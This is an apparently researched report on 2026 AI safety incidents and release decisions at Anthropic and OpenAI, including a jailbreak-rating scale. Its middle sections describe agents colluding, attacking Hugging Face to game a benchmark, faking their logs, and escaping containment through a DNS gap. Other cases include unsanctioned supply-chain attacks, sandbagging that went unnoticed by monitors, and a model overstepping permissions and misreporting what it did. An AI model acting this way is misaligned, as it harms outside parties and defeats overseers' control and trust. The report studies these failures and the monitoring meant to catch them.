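| Promise of 30 June | Later record |
|---|---|
| Publish more about a scale for rating jailbreaks | Anthropic published a draft soon after the return |
| Let outside researchers report jailbreaks | It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws |
| Reduce the new classifier's false positives | It did so with Fable 5.1, by its own figures |
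| Work towards a shared voluntary standard | It took part in the August review of the government's draft, and the final text is secret |
| Monitor jailbreak reports around the clock | Outsiders cannot see whether the team exists |
| Give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards | The framework provides for confidentiality, so there is little to check |
| Provide staff and computing power for government research | Anthropic gave no amounts to check against |

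The promise of early access may change less than it seems to. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and had cooperated on such tests for nearly two years. The government still issued the June order, because a company testing the finished product supplied the decisive information after the release. More testing beforehand makes such a surprise less likely, but when one occurs, the developer and the government also need a way to agree on how serious the finding is.

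### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed such a method together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter, explains that they modelled it on the system that companies use to rate ordinary software flaws. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
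- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about the technique?

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. If the answer to the first question is "no further at all", the rating stops at level 0, whatever the other answers are.

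Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been rated as dangerous, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

By this logic, Amazon's finding would also be at level 0 if Anthropic's comparison tests hold for everything the technique can do. The scale would have narrowed the dispute in June to one question that both sides could test, though it would not have ended it.

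The score also has a weakness, because it depends on what other models can do. As competitors release stronger models, the score of a jailbreak that would rate as severe today will fall towards 0, even though an attacker can still do the same harm with it. This suits a company deciding how urgently to act, since blocking one model achieves little when others offer the same help, but it is less suitable for a government worried about the total danger from all models.

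The draft does not specify who should assign the score. CNAS recommended that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and rate it themselves. This would be slower than letting the developer decide, but a developer has an interest in a low rating. CNAS also wanted cutting off public access to be a possible response. Anthropic promised to start adding protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but did not say when it would take a model offline, the step the government had asked for on 12 June.

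### What the shutdown cost customers

Fable 5 was available for little more than three days, then unavailable for about 18. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most people could switch to Opus 4.8, as Willison did. Software that requested Fable 5 by name received an error until someone changed it. No one has published an estimate of what the interruption cost.

Security teams had more to lose. Anthropic had greatly enlarged its programme only days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred security and technology executives signed an open letter saying the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Some signatories worked for companies with a stake in the matter, such as Google, a partner in the programme.

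Up to 2 June, the programme's first partners found about 180 serious flaws a day. If the shutdown had stopped all such work for the two weeks until the partial approval, it would have delayed the discovery of about 2,500 flaws. That is a rough upper limit, and the real number is probably much lower, because partners had other tools and already knew of more flaws than they could fix. Foreign partners waited longer. The approval of 26 June covered only US institutions, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest on 30 June. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch".

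The lasting effect may be uncertainty about whether the government will intervene again. In October Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that the government could take similar action, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A legal expert told Bloomberg Government that developers might become less willing to cooperate. If a company lets officials test its model and they still shut it down, other companies have less reason to volunteer theirs.

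### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A government had forced a leading chatbot, ChatGPT, offline once before, though only in one country. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, that it had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, that it did not check whether users were old enough, and that ChatGPT gave false information about real people. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

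In April the Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, name a valid legal basis for training, and let people object to the use of their data and correct or delete false information about themselves. It also had to ask users their age straight away and introduce a proper age check later. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after about four weeks.

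ChatGPT's absence from Italy lasted longer than Fable 5's absence, but OpenAI had a public list of tasks and deadlines, while Anthropic had a letter that did not explain the security concern in detail. OpenAI could also comply by blocking only Italy, because a company can estimate a user's location from their internet address, much as Malaysia and Indonesia later blocked Grok within their borders. An internet address does not show a user's nationality, so the order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too.

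The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT's return and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026, when ChatGPT had already been back in Italy for almost three years. A ruling against the Commerce Department's order would also come too late to affect when people could use the product. A developer can challenge such an order in court, but in both cases the authority decided within weeks when the product could return, long before any judge had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

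## Problems found before release: OpenAI's Astra models

The US government halted Fable 5 when the public was already using it. OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 was mainly caused by a research model that the company had no plans to release. Staged release cannot prevent harm from a model that the developer does not plan to release. If a model is meant for the public, the developer can at least test it before each stage and hold it back if it does badly, but this helps only if a bad result can change the launch date.

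### A fixed date and a movable one

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The tests took about a week, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before they began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests called the week tight but sufficient.

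Both accounts could be right, since a week may be enough to run a set of tests but far too little to retrain a model that fails them. More time might not have prevented the harm GPT-4o later became known for. The rushed tests covered dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, while the 2025 lawsuits concern months of conversation with people in distress.

In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights. Sam Altman announced the model in March, for release in "the coming months". In June he delayed it until later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result. In July he delayed it again, without a new date, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas before releasing weights it could not take back. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August.

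*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release. For biology, they fine-tuned it on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they fine-tuned it on hacking exercises. Both versions were still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below High in both fields. The biology version was at best slightly more capable than other downloadable models.

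This is the right test for a release that cannot be reversed, because it measures what other people could turn the model into. It has two weaknesses. An attacker in 2027 may have better methods than OpenAI's team had in 2025. Also, comparing a model with its downloadable rivals lets the acceptable level of danger rise whenever a rival publishes a stronger model.

OpenAI thus gave more time to the model it could not withdraw once released. This is partly sensible, but the reasoning that a hosted model can always be repaired later assumes that nothing very bad happens before the launch or between the launch and the repair.

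### An attack that began inside a test

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into vulnerable software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The company ran tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI calls a highly persistent internal model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

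OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal service, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another there. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given, by mistake, a task that required exploiting a flaw that could not be exploited. One of these agents started the main message board on the evening of 8 July. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

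Within about four hours, the agents had a universal way to produce the flags, according to a short summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. But they believed the scoring program would also check their records and disqualify any agent that had not got in by the intended route, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

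Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. Many also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained passages that an agent had successfully faked, all on a small scale. This is worrying beyond the incident itself because developers read those records to find out what their agents did.

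A small trial would probably not have revealed any of this. Suppose, as an invented example, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A trial with 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of including such an agent, while a run with 20,000 has an 86 per cent chance, and one is enough if the others join in. The usual calculations for trials also assume that runs are independent, which stopped being true in July.

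METR's account has limits, most of which METR discloses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI defined the period they could examine. They had about 1,300 very long records and gave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that, apart from the cuts it noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledged that it had worded some of the report to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders.

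An outage of the shared software service may have been a warning. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's reports, the service became unstable and went down on 4 July, and OpenAI began to handle this as a security incident the next day. If those dates are right, the company was already investigating the service three days before agents set up their main message board on it. OpenAI's internal messages from that weekend would show whether anyone suspected the agents and considered stopping the tests.

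### Less protection in the laboratory than outside it

OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. This should probably reassure customers, but it also means that OpenAI's researchers were using models with weaker safeguards than the public had.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains part of the gap. The company's monitoring had concentrated on coding agents used by staff and on the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every test in which a model used tools. Tests of hacking skill need a model that will attempt to hack, so the refusals that protect the public get in the way. This makes such tests among the most dangerous things a developer does with a model.

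The July attack was not the only case. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) lists several others:

- In June an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. The authorities learned of it in September. OpenAI said it had found no sign that anyone's patient records were involved.
- Agents used developer keys they had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau.
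- An internal model published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical proof.

TechSpot also notes that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

Independent testers have had the same trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that during a routine test of hacking ability, agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's programs depend on). Outside testing before release is still worth having, but it carries risks that calls for more of it usually overlook. Every tester needs containment as good as the developer's ought to be.

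So models like these can pose serious risks before release, contrary to the last assumption in the argument for staged release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI first applied that rule to Astra.

### Astra from the first warning to the launch

| 2026 | OpenAI's decisions |
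|---|---|
| 7 August | It finds that Astra may have Critical hacking abilities and starts to monitor all the model's work with tools |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts that run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
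| 28 September | It confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. During the pause, the company strengthened the barriers around its research systems and extended its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Fortune also noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached Critical. OpenAI's pause was narrower than that, and after two weeks the company continued with smaller training runs under stricter controls.

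A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two unknown flaws during the test. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

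An outside firm found a similar jump. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and Sol solved 34.

OpenAI announced the Critical rating and declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release in the same document, two days before the launch. Until then it had described the evidence as preliminary, and it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. It had applied its strictest security to Astra since August, without waiting for the final rating. But because the rating and the clearance were announced together, outsiders had no chance to object after the model was officially rated Critical and before it was cleared.

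The safeguards were substantial. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, and separate classifiers provided a further check. OpenAI also extended to customers the kind of monitor it now used on its own staff's agents. The monitor checks a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In August, OpenAI had estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

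OpenAI then released Astra in stages. The public got it on 3 September with its advanced security functions restricted. A small group of testers could use those functions first, and vetted defenders were to follow through Daybreak Blue, a tier of the Daybreak programme. OpenAI warned that the checks would cause more friction than it wanted in the long run and might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex could review a stopped action and continue, but a task run through the API would end. Customers who lost work or had to wait for the security functions had reason to be annoyed, but OpenAI had told them beforehand, so neither counts as a divergence from the plan.

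### Two tests of the same fault

OpenAI called Astra its best aligned model so far, partly because of a test based on the July attack. The researchers took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the security systems around them, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attacked the planted targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never attacked them.

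On 28 September AISI published a finding that seems to contradict this. In its simulations, Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding saw something unintentionally comical in OpenAI's comparison of the two generations.

| | OpenAI's planted targets | AISI's simulation |
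|---|---|---|
| What counted as a failure | Attacking the security systems around the test | Attacking outside software through an open internet connection |
| Astra | No attempts | 12 per cent of runs when the instructions did not mention the internet; 0.4 per cent when they ruled it out more explicitly |
| Compared with earlier OpenAI models | Much better | Worse |

The effect of the wording is probably the best clue to why the results differ. OpenAI's claims for Astra are mostly about explicit limits. For example, it reported that Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just rejected one of its commands. A model can reliably obey explicit prohibitions and still use things that nobody thought to prohibit. If that is true of Astra, both results are right, and the AISI result matters more for ordinary use, because people who give an agent a job rarely list everything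 it must not touch.

There are other possible reasons. OpenAI's test closely resembled an incident it had studied while preparing Astra, so the model may have learned to avoid that trap. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how the planted-target test related to the training and the July attack. It also added that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra is also better at hacking, and a model that cannot carry out a supply-chain attack will seldom be seen starting one. Finally, Astra sometimes recognised that AISI's simulation was fake, which could have made it bolder.

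It would be fairly easy to test these explanations by running Sol and Astra through both setups, with and without the explicit prohibition. If Astra also did badly in OpenAI's setup without the prohibition, the wording would explain the difference. If it still never touched the planted targets, familiarity with that trap would look more likely.

The disagreement matters more because OpenAI was relying on a monitor to catch what training had missed, and it reported at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. However, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was less inclined than Sol to break rules on its own.

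### The model that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

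*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the work it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it accurately told the user what it had done. The Journal described the model's behavior more bluntly, including attempts to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

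Together, the two faults hide more oversteps from users than either would alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model oversteps its permission in 1 per cent of tasks and admits it nine times out of ten. Users would then be unaware of an overstep in one task out of 1,000. If a newer model oversteps in 2 per cent of tasks and admits it seven times out of ten, that rises to six in 1,000. Hidden oversteps would be six times as common, even though the change on each separate test looks modest.

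Persistence may be part of the cause. In July, OpenAI wrote that another model, trained for long tasks, had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. A model that gives up at the first obstacle never gets the chance to overstep. If persistence is the only cause, GPT-6.1 Astra would overstep about as often per obstacle as GPT-6 Astra did, but would meet more obstacles. If it overstepped more often per obstacle, something in its training had made it worse. The two explanations call for different remedies, and OpenAI should have the records to tell them apart.

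Outside scientists welcomed the decision, with reservations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, found it peculiar that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford was glad that a company would stop a release but wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

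The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of a test result overriding a release date. OpenAI had released the April 2025 GPT-4o update despite testers' unease because its metrics were good. GPT-6.1 Astra also had an attractive selling point, but OpenAI cancelled it anyway. The company still had plenty of new products to offer, though, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and two smaller GPT-6 models had just appeared. Cancelling a model with no recent predecessor, in a month when a rival was launching, would be stronger evidence that OpenAI puts test results ahead of release dates.

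OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The model may have lost the two faults, or it may only have learned to pass the two tests. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily address the cause, and he wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. A convincing comparison would run GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the original evaluations and on new ones that nobody had used in training, such as AISI's simulation with the silent instructions. A count of real tasks in which the model's report to the user did not match its logged actions would be better still. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, similarly presents fixed evaluations as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring in use and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour.

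### The second pause

While GPT-6.1 Astra was under review, OpenAI's containment failed again. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The incident was much less serious than the July attack, and there is no sign that it harmed anyone, but OpenAI's controls fell short of what the company had described in August.

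| What OpenAI described in August | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|
| An alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity | The monitor raised one within 15 minutes, and a person responded 3 minutes later |
| For the gravest alerts, staff pause the work if they cannot rule out a real breach within 30 minutes | The run continued for about two and a half hours |
| One compromised program or service should not be enough to reach the internet | One gap in the DNS filtering was enough for limited contact |

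Detection worked well, but an automatic shutdown failed and somebody eventually had to end the run by hand. Staff may have judged that the alert was not grave, in which case the 30-minute rule did not apply. The problems with the network controls are harder to excuse, although OpenAI had said in August that it was still putting its new requirements in place.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned the training run for the model involved and planned to start again with better alignment training. It also added blocks in two independent layers, so that a single mistake should no longer be enough to cause a failure.

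In October OpenAI went further and said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It now has its strongest models continually attack the barriers to look for gaps. It also built the Control Room, a central system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop.

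The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so they leave out any delay before it. If the Control Room had existed on 20 September and the person who saw the alert had given the order at once, the agent would have had up to about 19 minutes online. That is far less than two and a half hours, but still a long time for a fast agent. Automatic stops could shorten it. OpenAI's monitors are now supposed to halt the work as soon as they detect that a model has reached the internet, though they were supposed to do something similar in September.

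### Reviews between the laboratory, the staff and the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends staged release to the period before a model's public release. The stages are research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review of both itself and its safeguards before moving to the next.

During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. 日本時事新聞 gives the company's reasons for being strictest at this stage: the models have not finished their safety training, a training run involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at, and research can use far larger teams of agents than customers do. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

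OpenAI next lets its staff use the model, a step it calls a major change in risk. The model leaves its container and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions, and it replays past coding tasks to see how the model behaves. During staff use, it applies the same classifiers against hacking and biological weapons that it plans to use for the public, and it monitors everything the model does.

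For a public release, OpenAI adds more tests, a system card and, for the most capable models, outside testers. It also reviews the alerts from the staff stage to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. This corrects a problem with GPT-4o in 2025, when concerns inside the company never became a formal finding.

The scheme would have changed only part of what happened in the summer of 2026. The July agents were in the research stage, where no review came before the test that went wrong. The scheme's containment and its requirement to monitor every frontier model would have helped there. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed going further by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument of the kind that aircraft makers and nuclear plants have to produce.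 OpenAI describes full safety cases for AI as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

### Who can overrule OpenAI

These events could be read as a sign that the system worked. OpenAI found a dangerous ability before the launch, slowed down, added protection, restricted the riskiest functions and cancelled the next model when it did worse. It published embarrassing details that it could probably have kept quiet, and let METR examine an attack while its own investigation was still going on. Anthropic lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days because of a government's decision, whereas OpenAI made its own decisions and mostly chose the more cautious option.

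But OpenAI itself writes the framework, designs the tests, sets the pass mark, runs most of the evaluations and decides what the results imply. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The board's safety committee oversees those decisions and, according to its chair, has twice formally asked for a delay. Not For Private Gain describes early signs that the nonprofit behind OpenAI is not exercising the oversight it promised when the company restructured. It adds that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access to do so, but acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

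A company can also change its rules while it is applying them. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, as its first Critical model approached release. A framework that old may well need rewriting. The same month, Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

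The critics' strongest point is that outsiders could check very little about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said that the model had missed the bar but did not publish what the bar was. The model may have fallen so far below it that any company would have cancelled, or it may have missed narrowly and OpenAI was being strict. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they also cannot know whether a later model cleared the same bar or a lower one. The decision is still good evidence that OpenAI was not just trying to look careful, because a developer with only that aim had less drastic options than giving up a flagship model. But that evidence is limited to one decision, made under one set of commercial conditions.

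OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. The arrangement has rules for resolving disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. Its value depends largely on how those rules work when findings are unfavourable. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its launch and could not draw firm conclusions, and OpenAI had the right to cut METR's report. OpenAI would face a real check if assessors had enough time to reach a finding and could publish an unfavourable one before launch, or if it published a pass mark before running the test.
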